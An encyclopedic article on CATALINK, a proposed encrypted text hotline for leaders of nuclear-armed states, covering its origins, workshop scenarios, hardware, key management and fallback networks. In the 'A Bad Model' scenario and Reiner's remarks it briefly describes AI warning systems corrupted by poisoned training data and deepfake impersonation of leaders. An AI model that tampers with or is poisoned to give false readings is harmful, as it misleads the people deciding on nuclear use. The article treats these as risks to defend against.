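# CATALINK: a proposed last-resort hotline between the leaders of nuclear-armed states

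## What CATALINK is and where it came from

CATALINK is a proposed text-messaging system for the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states. It would let them reach one another when their ordinary channels have failed, or when they no longer trust those channels, so that they can pull back from a nuclear war or stop one that has already started. The name joins "cataclysm" and "link".

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank based in the United States, runs the CATALINK project. A leader would type a message on a small single-purpose device, the Puck. A routing interface, the Broker, would send it over whatever networks still worked, with a purpose-built network, ROCCS, as a fallback. IST's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the system as an addition to governments' existing hotlines, not a replacement for them.

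### Hotlines and nuclear command systems

A hotline is a dedicated communication link that governments set up in advance for use in a crisis. Some carry text, like the one between Washington and Moscow, and others are telephone lines. Hotlines usually connect adversaries, but occasionally they connect allies.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send out its orders. These systems mainly reach the state's own forces. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022), a study of hotlines by two communication scholars, describes the American version as including satellites and radars that watch for missiles, fixed and airborne command posts, and the land lines, satellite links and radios that connect the president to the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. It puts the number of separate communications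 systems at between 100 and 200. NC3 has to make the weapons available when an authorised order comes (positive control) and prevent any unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use (negative control).

Hotlines and NC3 overlap in places. The National Military Command Center at the Pentagon houses the American end of the Washington–Moscow hotline and also coordinates communication with US nuclear forces. Some specialists wanted to separate CATALINK from NC3 altogether, arguing that NC3 concerns the control of weapons. CATALINK's founding report, the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), disagrees. It argues that NC3 has no agreed definition and that each state's nuclear systems are tied to those of its rivals, which it calls "global NC3 interdependence". It also suggests that governments might one day install CATALINK inside their own NC3.

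IST now distinguishes CATALINK more clearly from NC3, describing it as parallel and separate, though it expects the equipment to need connections to at least a few national systems. The clearer distinction probably makes the idea easier to propose to governments, few of which would want jointly designed equipment in their chain of command.

### The Washington–Moscow line

The strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, were among those who called for a direct line between Washington and Moscow before 1962, according to *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022). During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two capitals went through the embassies and took up to half a day. Shah and Walker, in *Zoom Won’t Stop A Nuclear War*, blame this delay for deepening the mistrust on both sides. The crisis led the two governments to sign a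 memorandum in June 1963 setting up a Direct Communications Link. The memorandum did not oblige either government to use the line and set no rigid protocol for its use.

The first version of the Washington–Moscow hotline, which Taylor and Bean date from 1963 to 1978, sent encrypted text between teletype machines at the Pentagon and machines at the Kremlin and the Communist Party's headquarters in Moscow. It used a transatlantic cable, with a radio circuit as backup. Accidents interrupted the connection often enough that in 1971 the two governments agreed to replace the radio circuit with satellites, which came into service in 1978. Fax machines replaced the teletype in 1986. The red telephone on the president's desk is a Hollywood invention, but many State Department officials thought the line already had a voice channel when the two sides were considering adding one in the 1980s.

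The present form of the Washington–Moscow hotline dates from 2007, or from 2008 according to the timeline in the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. It is a dedicated computer network that runs over satellite links and fibre-optic cable. Operators coordinate by chat and send formal messages by email.

American officials first used the link after the assassination of John F. Kennedy in November 1963. The two governments first used it in a developing war in June 1967, when Israel was fighting its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, opened the exchange by urging President Lyndon Johnson to help end the fighting. Johnson replied that American deployments in the region were not hostile to Soviet interests. Kosygin doubted this and later sent a veiled threat. Johnson responded by moving more ships into the area. Kosygin went no further, and the crisis faded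 once Israeli forces had made their gains and stood down.

Taylor and Bean report two readings of the episode. Egilsson, writing in 2003, credited the hotline with clearing up misunderstandings that could have led to escalation. Simon and Simon, in 2017, found that Soviet officials had also used it to hide their intentions, gain time and threaten intervention. Both readings can be true, but the second counts against assuming that a hotline calms a crisis just by existing. Richard Nixon's administration used the same link in 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, to keep up pressure on Moscow.

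### Which states have a line to which

France and Britain set up their own links to Moscow in the 1960s, and other pairs followed from the 1990s on. IST counts eight bilateral hotlines dedicated to nuclear de-escalation between nuclear-armed states. Walker and Facini's atlas, which IST published, also includes military, cyber and space channels, so the same eight pairs have many more entries.

| Pair | Hotline opened, according to IST | Further channels in Walker and Facini's atlas |
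|---|---|---|
| United States–Russia | 1963 | Space; cyber; Syria; Ukraine |
| Russia–France | 1966 | None |
| Russia–United Kingdom | 1967 | None |
| Russia–China | 1998 | Defence ministries |
| United States–China | 1998 | Space; cyber; defence telephone; defence audio and video |
| India–Pakistan | 2004 | Heads of militaries; sector commanders; prime ministers; terrorism |
| India–China | 2010 | Armies; foreign ministers |
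| United States–India | 2015 | None |

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and 28 of those pairs have no hotline on IST's list. Israel and North Korea have no hotline with any other nuclear-armed state. Pakistan has one only with India, and Britain and France each have one only with Russia. Some of these gaps matter little. The United States and Britain, for example, have several secure channels, although neither government has officially designated any of them a hotline. The gap between the United States and North Korea matters more, because the two have threatened each other with war. North Korea's known lines run mostly to South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, and Taylor and Bean recorded most of those lines as out of operation in 2022.

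The atlas has 26 entries, some of them for lines that had already closed. Besides the channels in the table, it covers the links between Washington and London, a line between Russia and NATO, and one that Russia and Israel opened in 2015 to avoid clashes over Syria. Shah and Walker spoke in 2021 of "nearly one dozen" links. None of these figures is simply wrong, because the count depends on what qualifies as a hotline, and Taylor and Bean argue that specialists keep revising that category. Some writers reserve the word for lines between heads of government in an acute crisis. Others include military lines, or the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987 so that officials below the top level could exchange routine notifications. Leaders' personal mobile phones make the category even harder to define.

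The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) takes a strict view in *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), where it criticizes the lack of authoritative criteria and warns against treating informal channels as equivalent to hotlines. Even the strict count of eight may be too high. Walker and Facini note that experts assume the 2004 link between the Indian and Pakistani foreign ministries is obsolete or out of use, and Taylor and Bean list a 2004 agreement on a line between the two heads of state as not yet implemented. Sources also disagree on dates. The atlas lists the British–Russian line under 1996, but its text places the agreement in the aftermath of the Cuban crisis, which fits the 1967 date given by IST and by Taylor and Bean.

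In every count, each hotline between nuclear-armed states joins only two parties, so a leader could not use one to send the same message to three others at once. This limitation, and the fact that some pairs of these states have no hotline, make up the diplomatic half of the case for CATALINK. The technical half came out of a series of workshops in California.

### The workshops of 2019

The workshop series began in October 2018 with a meeting on whether social media could set off a nuclear war. Technology for Global Security, a small nonprofit, organised it with the Nautilus Institute, which studies security in Asia and the Pacific, and Stanford University's Preventive Defense Project. The same three groups held the second workshop at Stanford's Hoover Institution in January 2019. It covered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems around the world. The participants concluded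 that some of these systems would fail under stress and that the failure could itself lead to a nuclear war.

At that meeting, Eric Grosse, a former vice president of security and privacy engineering at Google, proposed a private, highly secure "thin line" between nuclear commanders, a low-bandwidth link that carries short text and little else. He reasoned that simpler systems are more secure because they have fewer places for a flaw or a hidden weakness. Grosse developed this argument in a May 2019 paper, *Security at Extreme Scales*. That month, Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute and Philip Reiner of Technology for Global Security, with Binoy Kampmark and Deborah Gordon, published the synthesis report of the January workshop.

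A third workshop, at Stanford on 21 and 22 October 2019, started from Grosse's proposal. Technology for Global Security and the Nautilus Institute convened it with the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a foundation in Iowa, and the MacArthur Foundation funded it. Participants from industry, government and universities read a short version of the proposal, "The Pitch", and heard talks on open-source hardware, formal verification (computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and the history of hotlines. Alexa Wehsener spoke on deep learning in NC3.

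In one talk, the cryptographer Thomas Berson discussed the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher now used worldwide. It came out of an open international competition that the US standards agency launched in 1997. The National Security Agency only reviewed the work and gave feedback, so that foreigners would have less reason to suspect the result. IST still cites that competition as its model for winning trust in CATALINK.

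The participants then worked through four crisis scenarios, one of which involved bargaining with terrorists. They considered several kinds of user and chose messages between leaders as the first application, because it was narrow and, in their judgement, the most likely to bring global benefits. They decided that text, possibly with images, would be enough, and that video would need too much bandwidth and could lead leaders to misread each other's body language.

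### From *Last Chance* to the 2022 brochure

*Last Chance*, the report of the October workshop, appeared on 14 May 2020 and described the system under the name CATALINK. Staff of Technology for Global Security, the Nautilus Institute and the Stanley Center wrote it, and no individual signed it. The Nautilus Institute's web edition is dated 23 May, so citations give different dates. *Last Chance* estimated that a first prototype of the Puck would take 12 months and cost $10 million to $12 million.

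Technology for Global Security changed its name to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) soon afterwards. The May report was published under the old name, but a study of nuclear hotlines that the organisation co-published in October 2020 uses the new one. IST's later accounts also apply the new name to earlier events, so they may refer to an "IST workshop" in 2019, before the organisation had that name. The 2022 brochure credits the 2019 meetings to IST alone, leaving out the Nautilus Institute and the Preventive Defense Project.

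Sahil Shah and Leah Walker presented the proposal to a wider public in *Foreign Policy* on 19 April 2021. Shah was then a policy fellow at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, and Walker was a fellow at IST. They argued that existing hotlines were neither universal nor interoperable, and that a crisis among nuclear powers might not stay between two of them. They said leaders using a hotline must be able to trust the identity of the person at the other end, the system itself and the message. They also wrote that the project had "gone beyond the conceptual stage" and was ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. The European Leadership Network reproduced this passage in *ELN Policy Fellow Sahil Shah co-authored an op-ed in Foreign Policy Magazine* (2021).

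CATALINK predates that 2021 article. Grosse's suggestion was by then more than two years old, and the design had been in print for eleven months. The claim about its maturity is also somewhat overstated. A year later, the Institute for Security and Technology's own brochure, *The CATALINK Brief*, still described advisers as developing "the conceptual system".

That brochure summarized the case against existing hotlines in four complaints. Governments distrust one another too much to invest in them. The technology is often unreliable, and some nuclear states lack the expertise to improve it. The term "hotline" is defined so loosely that unencrypted channels count. A global system is also hard to design for nine nuclear-armed states and their allies. Walker and Andrew Facini's atlas, published in July 2022, provided the evidence on which pairs of states had hotlines.

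Several people from the early years have stayed. Grosse wrote the paper on the system's cryptography, has been central to designing and coding the Puck, and spoke at IST's February 2026 workshop on crisis communications in Geneva. Reiner is IST's chief executive. Shah had joined IST's nuclear policy team by November 2025, alongside Sylvia Mishra, who came to the project after its founding and is now IST's director of nuclear policy. In November 2026, when it published Murphy's *Lost Signals* (2026), a report on threats to crisis communications, IST still listed CATALINK as a current project, a blueprint and prototype effort that no state had yet adopted.

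## The crises it was designed for

CATALINK is meant for the start of a war, when each side tries to cut the other's networks. Warning systems then produce reports that nobody can confirm, and a leader who cannot ask the adversary about them has to guess. The Nautilus Institute and its partners argued in *Last Chance* that leaders could then decide in panic. A leader who expects to lose contact with the nuclear forces might launch early, to use the weapons before losing them.

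### Communications as an early target

Commanders attack communications because almost every weapon depends on them. In *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, a paper for the October 2019 workshop, Bracken (2020) describes how American planners expected the Soviet Union to carry out such an attack. Many of their war games opened with a nuclear strike on Washington and explosions high above Nebraska. The electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from these explosions, a burst of energy that damages electronics, would knock out the power and telephone networks. The United States would still have had weapons, but its retaliation would have been poorly coordinated. By the 1980s communications had become the weak point of the American nuclear forces, and the government spent heavily on protecting them.

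Philip Reiner of IST said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022) that attackers in present-day wars go for communications first "almost a hundred percent of the time". Early in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia hacked satellite communications that the Ukrainian military relied on. Walker and Wehsener (2022) warn in *To the Point of Failure* that such an attack could disable a crisis line even if nobody aimed at it. In 1987, Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, pointed out that the Washington–Moscow hotline could work in a nuclear war only if both sides spared the capitals.

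Communications can also break down when nobody has attacked them. By Bracken's account, the hijackers of 11 September 2001 paralysed parts of the American command system, although their targets were buildings. Military headquarters waited fourteen minutes for a civil aviation official to join an emergency conference call, and the official who joined knew no emergency procedures. President George W. Bush, in the air and out of touch with the Pentagon, was heading for a base where an unrelated exercise had brought out live nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin wanted reassurance about the raised American alert level, but the White House could not connect him to Bush. Because the failed link was between the White House and the president's aircraft, a better line between Washington and Moscow would not have helped, though a device that travelled with the president might have.

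Walker and Wehsener add an older case. In 1961 a link failed by accident between NORAD, which watches for attacks on North America, and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and missiles. The Strategic Air Command lost contact with three missile-warning systems and could not tell whether an attack had begun. Neither failure led to war, so they are evidence that silence can look like an attack, but not that it usually leads to one.

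Bracken's conclusions only partly support the case for new equipment. He thinks drill and experience matter more to performance under stress than better software or hardened systems. He also recommends that governments distinguish, in their war plans, between attacks meant to destroy enemy communications and attacks that damage them incidentally. Such restraint would help protect existing hotlines.

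### Warnings that leaders cannot check

A speaker at the 2019 workshop estimated that about 39 percent of American nuclear command, control and communications systems could use some form of AI. Possible tasks included recognising signals and images, transcribing speech and spotting anomalies. Neural networks used for these tasks sometimes raise false alarms, and operators have to keep testing and retraining them.

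In the 2022 interview, Reiner sorted the dangers into three levels. At the tactical level, someone tampers with a model so that it gives a false reading, and the surrounding system is too complex for its operators to find the fault. At the operational level, signal, decision and action follow one another so quickly that nobody has time to stop an error. Reiner recalled a former national security adviser who had three minutes to interpret a warning, after which the president had four to respond. At the strategic level, rivals watch each other's systems, and deterrence becomes less stable if they doubt that those systems work. Reiner had seen no sign that the United States would hand launch decisions to machines, but he was less sure about Russia and China. AI models have become far more capable since 2022, but they can still receive corrupted data, and their users can still run out of time.

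Forged messages are another danger. Walker and Wehsener report that Russian prank callers reached Boris Johnson and Emmanuel Macron by posing as other leaders. Deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio and video, make this easier. Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, warns that in a crisis, when speed can outweigh caution, a convincing fake could set off a military response. According to King's College London's *New study analyses impact of emerging technology on nuclear safety*, which reports research independent of CATALINK, the most dangerous technologies include deepfakes and satellite spoofing, the broadcasting of false signals to satellites. The experts in that study also worried that deepfakes inside classified data could make leaders distrust their own intelligence services. A secure hotline can protect leaders from impersonators but can't keep deepfakes out of intelligence files.

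Paul Davis of RAND, an American research organisation, disputes the idea that technology must leave leaders with less and less time. He argues that short deadlines come from policy, above all from plans to launch on warning of an attack, and that nuclear-armed states could agree to give up those plans. *Last Chance* records his objection in a footnote and uses a table of his to show when a system like CATALINK would be necessary.

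### Seven conditions

Davis's table lists seven conditions a communication system could be in, four for an American conflict with another nuclear power and three for a regional conflict such as one between India and Pakistan. The last column below gives the judgement in *Last Chance*.

| Case | Conflict | Links and atmosphere | Demand for messages | Security and operation | Leaders trust the system's controllers | CATALINK-style system necessary |
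|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US with Russia, China or North Korea | Normal | Normal | Normal | Yes | No |
| 2 | Same | Space systems down; noisy atmosphere | Very high | Normal | Yes | No |
| 3 | Same | Satellites and undersea cables down or dubious; noisy atmosphere | Very high | Security badly degraded; operation degraded | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Same | As in case 3 | Very high | As in case 3 | No | Yes |
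| 5 | Regional | Normal | Normal | Normal | Yes | No |
| 6 | Regional | Normal except in the region; noisy atmosphere | High | Security badly degraded; operation degraded | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Regional | As in case 6 | High | As in case 6 | No | Yes |

A nuclear explosion or a solar storm makes the atmosphere noisy for some hours, which interferes with radio. Demand rises sharply in a crisis and can overwhelm a network that still works, though a few lines of text need much less capacity than a call. Attacks from outside, betrayal from inside and flaws built into the hardware degrade security. Operation suffers when the people running the system are incompetent or overwhelmed.

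*Last Chance* does not call for CATALINK when satellites are lost during a surge in traffic (case 2), presumably because the cables still work and leaders can trust them. In all four cases where it does call for the system, attackers have compromised the networks, the operators are struggling, and the links are damaged. Because the table changes several conditions together, it cannot show whether compromised networks alone would justify a new system.

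In cases 4 and 7, trust in the controllers of the official system fails because a government has split into factions or a leader distrusts equipment that the adversary runs. A separate device could then let a leader bypass that system, but only if the leader's opponents at home do not control it too.

### "A Bad Model"

The organisers of the October 2019 workshop wrote its four scenarios to strain communications in different ways, so the scenarios show how a crisis could unfold but not how likely it is.

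"A Bad Model" begins with a NATO aircraft on exercise accidentally launching several missiles, which hit Russian missile batteries in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO can find out from its own crew that nobody ordered the strike, but Moscow cannot, and takes it for a step towards seizing Kaliningrad. The American president could promptly send a message admitting the mistake and offering flight data, but this could not prove good faith, because a government that had planned the attack might send the same message.

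Russia then puts its conventional and nuclear forces in the region on alert. Washington, in turn, cannot tell whether the alert is a precaution or a preparation to retaliate. The Russian president could explain the alert and say what would end it, such as a halt to the exercise. American commanders would still have to watch what the Russian forces did.

Next, an American early-warning system that relies on several layers of AI reports a rising and unprecedented probability of a Russian counterattack. Its engineers cannot explain the alerts. A private company passes on intelligence that an earlier Russian cyberattack may have corrupted the models by manipulating their training data. Some of the reported movements of Russia's long-range nuclear forces may therefore never have happened, and nobody in Washington can tell which.

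A leader's message helps least at this stage. The Russian president could deny that the forces had moved, but an attacker would deny it too, and in this scenario Russia may have planted the error. Asking would also reveal to Moscow that Washington doubts its own warning system. Only evidence from sensors that do not feed the suspect models could show whether the forces had moved. An exchange between the two presidents could slow both sides down while analysts looked for that evidence.

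The scenario ends with a need for two secure links, one between leaders and one between the officials who handle operations and warnings. CATALINK as first proposed would supply only the link between leaders.

### "Kinetic Escalation"

In the second crisis, an American carrier group is passing through the Taiwan Strait when a clash sinks a US frigate and two Chinese attack submarines. Automated response systems that use machine learning seem to have helped start the shooting. Each leader therefore needs to know whether the other ordered the attack, and may be unsure what happened on their own side. Either leader could send a message saying that no order had been given, but they could establish what the automated systems did only by examining the systems' records.

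Both navies send rescuers into the same waters, where they risk colliding or firing on each other. The leaders could agree by message on separate search areas and have their commanders work out the details. Each side could then see whether the other stayed in its area.

In one scenario, an American military satellite link fails for no clear reason. Washington suspects a Chinese cyberattack but cannot prove it. Meanwhile, US intelligence hears that orders to fire may be going to China's mobile intercontinental missiles over links that carry both conventional and nuclear traffic. The Chinese president could deny both the cyberattack and the orders. Washington would find the first denial almost impossible to check, and the second would become credible only as time passed without a launch.

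The United States then raises its alert level and flies nuclear-capable bombers to the region to show resolve. Beijing cannot tell these moves from preparation for a strike. The American president could use CATALINK to explain their purpose and limits, but the bombers would still be in the region.

By the end of the scenario, both leaders want to negotiate, but neither will call first for fear of looking weak. Nothing suggests that the existing line between Washington and Beijing has failed, so a new device would not remove the obstacle. It might make calling first less risky by keeping the message private. Routine exchanges between the two leaders' offices might reduce that risk further, because one more message would then reveal less.

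A message can get through and still be misunderstood, as happened in Syria. Steins recounts that Russia used its military line with the United States to tell American forces to leave a position before an attack. The Americans replied that they were staying, but Russia misread their intent and attacked anyway. Dozens of Russians were killed or wounded.

### What the scenarios changed in the proposal

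The other two scenarios fitted CATALINK less well. In "Red Sky in Morning", North Korea puts its troops on their highest alert without explanation, closes its diplomatic channels and ignores the inter-Korean hotline. A private network of contacts has to work out what is happening and tell other governments. In "The Hunt is On", a terrorist group may have hidden dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material, in several capitals. The CIA has 48 hours to open negotiations through Saudi and Turkish intermediaries. CATALINK's users would have to exchange encryption keys in person beforehand, which rules out strangers and terrorists.

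Only "Kinetic Escalation" focused on communication between two nuclear powers. The participants still gave priority to leaders, partly because a design suited to one of these situations would work poorly in the others. They also thought leaders would need an existing relationship before trusting such a system.

The scenarios gave the participants reasons for a text system without video. Delay disrupts voice conversations, whereas leaders who need translators have to wait anyway. Images such as a radar track or flight recorder data could be worth sending as evidence of an accident. Text can lack nuance and human contact, and some participants would ideally have had both text and voice. The participants also suggested short messages with meanings agreed in advance, such as "I intend to stand down". Because any single route might fail, they wanted software to choose among several based on the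 length of the message.

The participants thought Signal, the encrypted messaging app, would be good enough for many other purposes, even in a crisis, as long as mobile networks worked. In the dirty-bomb scenario, a quick and stable connection mattered more than the strongest encryption. One group imagined an "I Care Extra" button that would shut down everything on a phone except an app like Signal. Signal might not work in China, however. This limited the case for CATALINK to situations in which commercial services fail or leaders cannot trust them.

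### Later exercises in London and Geneva

IST returned to these questions in London on 3 and 4 May 2023, with participants from countries including the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan. *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) reports that two groups worked through a US–China crisis over Taiwan and a crisis involving China, India and Pakistan. The participants wanted to verify intelligence before sharing it or making public statements, and found that large language models and deepfakes made this harder. They were reluctant to recommend attacks but broadly agreed on moving forces into the region to show resolve, the kind of move that helps frighten the other side in "Kinetic Escalation".

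The London group was more critical of commercial apps than the 2019 workshop had been. Cyberattacks before a nuclear launch could disable mobile networks, and the apps usually run on personal phones, which are hard to secure. Walker and Wehsener had already reported that Macron changed phones after reports that spyware had targeted his.

Participants disagreed about where CATALINK would be most useful. Some wanted to reserve it for heads of state, while others saw more value in links between military commanders. Several thought that non-nuclear states should have access, since a nuclear crisis would probably involve one, as the war in Ukraine does. Most considered bilateral hotlines insufficient, but some feared that messages among several parties would make intentions less clear. Others suggested repairing existing lines first, starting with the one between the Indian and Pakistani foreign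 secretaries.

Several participants also argued that hotlines work best while a government is still undecided about war. A state that has chosen to attack is unlikely to give away its advantage by announcing the attack. This limits CATALINK's value against a deliberate first strike, though the system might still help end a war that has already begun. According to Wehsener and Mishra, everyone agreed that the system could help as an addition to existing channels. IST had convened the meeting to discuss its own project, so the participants' agreement is weak evidence of what governments would decide.

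The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran its next exercise in Geneva on 18 February 2026. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (IST, 2026) describes the scenario, a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries with various conventional and cyber capabilities. Damage to undersea cables first cut off the internet and secure military communications. Over several turns, the players received unreliable and incomplete information while further technical failures accumulated.

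As the networks degraded, the players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from accidental failure. They needed to know which it was to decide whether to respond with diplomacy or force. They tried to reach one another through social media and public addresses, but had no good way to judge whether such statements were sincere. Intermediaries and diplomats could authenticate a message, but took too long. IST concluded from these preliminary findings that the lack of trusted and resilient communications could speed up escalation.

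The exercise only partly supports that conclusion. The organisers built the communication failures into the story, so the players' confusion is weak evidence of how often real networks would fail this way. A working hotline might have let the players confirm who was writing to them, but it could not have shown who or what had damaged the cables. IST's account describes no comparison group that faced the same crisis with a working hotline, so the size of any benefit is unmeasured.

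## How the system would work

### The path of a message

A leader who wants to send a message logs in to the Puck, types the text and chooses one or more recipients. The Puck encrypts the text before it leaves the device. The Broker then picks the quickest and most secure path, which could be a satellite, a mobile network, a cable or ROCCS.

The recipient gets an alert that a message is waiting. The recipient's Puck may be off, because the Nautilus Institute and its partners planned for Pucks to connect only periodically while ROCCS stayed on all the time. The alert therefore presumably has to come from the network equipment. The recipient starts the Puck, which decrypts the message and checks it with a key that the two leaders exchanged in person long before. The sender gets a read receipt only after these steps. The receipt proves that a device with the right key opened the message, but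 not that the leader understood it. The recipient's side translates the text and can answer by the same route.

The Broker was added after the 2020 design, which had only the Puck and ROCCS, with a loosely described switch between networks. By October 2022 Reiner was describing all three parts, including the Broker, to the Future of Life Institute. The Institute for Security and Technology's FAQ is still inconsistent about where the Broker sits. It describes the Broker as finding a route through the ROCCS mesh, but also describes ROCCS as one of several networks the Broker can use. The second description fits the design better, because ordinary networks would be enough in peacetime.

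### The Puck

*Security at Extreme Scales* (Grosse, 2019) draws on Grosse's experience at Google, where Gmail and related products ran on about two billion lines of code and the company kept them safe by constantly finding and repairing flaws. Because a hotline may get no second chance, Grosse wanted something closer to a Unix computer of the late 1970s, small enough for sceptics to check all of it. He cited the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who distinguished software so simple that it obviously has no flaws from software so complicated that it has no obvious flaws.

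The Puck specified in 2020 is a bare-bones computer for short text messages, and possibly images and voice. It has 1 gigabyte of memory, a micro USB port for a keyboard or screen, and an HDMI connector for images. It runs on 12 volts, which a battery or generator can supply. The designers also wanted it to have no autocorrect, because swapped words could change the meaning of a message.

CATALINK would use a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open definition of the instructions a chip must carry out. Anyone can build a RISC-V chip without a licence, so a government could design its own or adopt an open design, then have it made in a factory it trusts. Google engineer Ron Minnich (2020), in *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted*, compared a $1,000 RISC-V board with a conventional $30 board that was nearly ten times as powerful, and so offered about 300 times the performance per dollar. But a text device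 needs little speed, and the simplest RISC-V boards cost $5.

Firmware, the software that starts a computer, is a good place for attackers to hide malicious code. Most PC makers release theirs only as machine code, which is hard for outsiders to check. The Puck would use oreboot, an open-source alternative written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors common in programs written in C. Each stage of start-up would verify the next, beginning from a component that nobody can modify.

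The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every other program depends on it. Grosse had suggested a tiny version of Linux, or OpenBSD. The 2020 specification instead uses seL4, which has about ten thousand lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux or Windows. seL4's developers have a computer-checked proof that the code meets its own specification. One speaker at the October 2019 workshop said testing and patching would not be enough for a hotline, because it might send only one packet every five years and that packet has to arrive.

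The developer microkerneldude announced the proof for 64-bit RISC-V chips 26 days after *Last Chance*, in the blog post *seL4 is verified on RISC-V!* (2020). The Puck's designers had also suggested a 32-bit chip to save space and power, but it would have needed a separate proof. The developers later extended their result to the machine code the processor runs, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. In December 2021 the research group Trustworthy Systems reported a proof that seL4 also enforces confidentiality on RISC-V.

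These proofs assume the hardware works correctly. They also cover only the kernel, so an error in the Puck's messaging program could still garble or expose a message. Reiner said in 2022 that the team still had to get the Puck and Broker code ready for verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 brief is therefore describing a goal when it presents mathematical proof as guaranteeing the whole system's reliability.

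### Keys and ciphers

Each pair of leaders would share a symmetric key, a secret string of characters used to both encrypt and decrypt messages. Public-key encryption would remove the need to meet to exchange the key, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key systems in use in 2020. Berson (2020) concluded in *The AES Project* that a hotline probably needs no new cryptography if its users know one another in advance and deliver their keys by hand.

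Each sender would also choose a cipher. The designers considered AES-256-GCM, a form of the Advanced Encryption Standard, but did not want to impose an ageing American standard on everyone. Any cipher would have to provide authenticated encryption, which adds a tag to the message that only someone with the key can compute. If anybody alters the message on the way, the tag no longer matches and the recipient's Puck rejects it. The drawback of letting senders choose is that every Puck might need code for nine different ciphers, one for each leader.

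If every pair of users shares its own key, *n* users need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. Nine leaders would need 9 × 8/2 = 36 keys, and each leader would hold eight. *Last Chance* allows for up to fourteen users if five NATO states with a role in delivering nuclear weapons join, who would need 14 × 13/2 = 91 keys. A separate key for each direction would double both totals.

Separate keys limit the damage from a theft. Someone who copies the key shared by India and Pakistan cannot use it to read messages between the United States and China. But a thief who extracts all eight keys from one leader's Puck forces that leader to replace them through eight more in-person exchanges, perhaps during a war.

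Grosse set out the protocol in a paper called "Hotline Cryptography". In a companion podcast, *Security Through Simplicity*, Grosse (2020) explained that the system had to resist well-resourced attackers and still be simple enough for rival states to review. The current FAQ from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) refers readers to the paper but gives PGP, an encryption program that normally uses public keys, as an example of the key exchange. The 2020 specification avoided public keys for leaders, and an earlier IST FAQ describes the same exchange in person without mentioning PGP. The mention of PGP is probably loose wording rather than a change of design, although *Last Chance* did foresee public keys in a version for more users.

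### Deepfakes and stolen keys

Unlike a telephone call, a text-only system cannot carry a deepfake voice or video, and a forger without the key cannot write a message that the recipient's Puck will accept. But IST overstates this protection in its FAQ by claiming that an impostor would have to steal the key physically from the leader. Both leaders hold the same key, so an attacker could take it from either side, and could copy it without removing anything. *Arms Control Opportunities from Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command* (Forden, 2019), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, identified keys stored in computer memory as a potential weak spot.

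An attacker who copied an encryption key could read all the messages between the two leaders and impersonate each to the other. A tampered Puck would be worse, because it could display one text and send another. Users need a password and a physical security key to log in, which protects a lost Puck but doesn't stop an aide who has both. The 2020 plan includes distress codes to warn the other side that the system may be compromised, but these help only if someone has noticed the problem. If a deepfake seen elsewhere has already fooled a leader, encryption can't correct the mistake.

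### Ten minutes each way

*Last Chance* estimates that one message would take roughly 10 minutes. This includes starting the Puck, typing, slow radio delivery, decryption, a first translation by a person, and reading. This is a best case that assumes the recipient's Puck and its operator are ready. A question and its answer could therefore take up to 20 minutes, plus the time the recipient needs to think.

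Reiner recalled seven minutes for interpreting a warning and responding to it. A question sent at the start of that period would not arrive before it ended, and the answer would come 13 minutes too late. For the answer to arrive in time, each message could take at most three and a half minutes, and the recipient would have to reply at once.

The prearranged messages suggested at the 2019 workshop would save time because staff could write and translate them in advance. The designers did not estimate the saving, but if typing and translation take six of the ten minutes, a prepared message would take four minutes and an exchange eight. That saves 12 minutes but is still one minute too long to meet the deadline. Keeping the Puck switched on during a crisis would save a little more. Prepared messages also cover only foreseen situations. On these figures, CATALINK suits a crisis that builds over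 hours much better than a warning of incoming missiles.

### ROCCS in peacetime, crisis and war

In peacetime the Pucks would need only a basic connection for tests and training. The commercial internet could provide it, ideally with some capacity reserved for them. In a crisis, ROCCS could also use satellites, fibre-optic cables and radio. If those began to fail, governments could deploy private networks between continents or within a region such as South Asia.

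Nuclear explosions may leave no satellites or cables and may disrupt radio for hours. Commercial wireless networks are a poor fallback because they are built for efficiency and use narrow, well-known frequency bands that cheap equipment can jam. CATALINK would therefore use a mesh network, in which surviving Pucks would connect through whatever relays still worked, with help from balloons, drones or miniature satellites. Such networks worked in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but each covered a single city, while CATALINK would have to cross oceans.

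Text makes the task easier because it can be sent over a slower link than speech. Shannon's law gives the highest reliable speed of a link as *C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *B* is the bandwidth, *S* the signal power and *N* the noise power. A channel 100 hertz wide, with noise as strong as the signal, can carry at most 100 × log₂ 2 = 100 bits per second. At that speed, a 200-character message at eight bits per character would take at least 16 seconds to send, and normal speech could not be sent.

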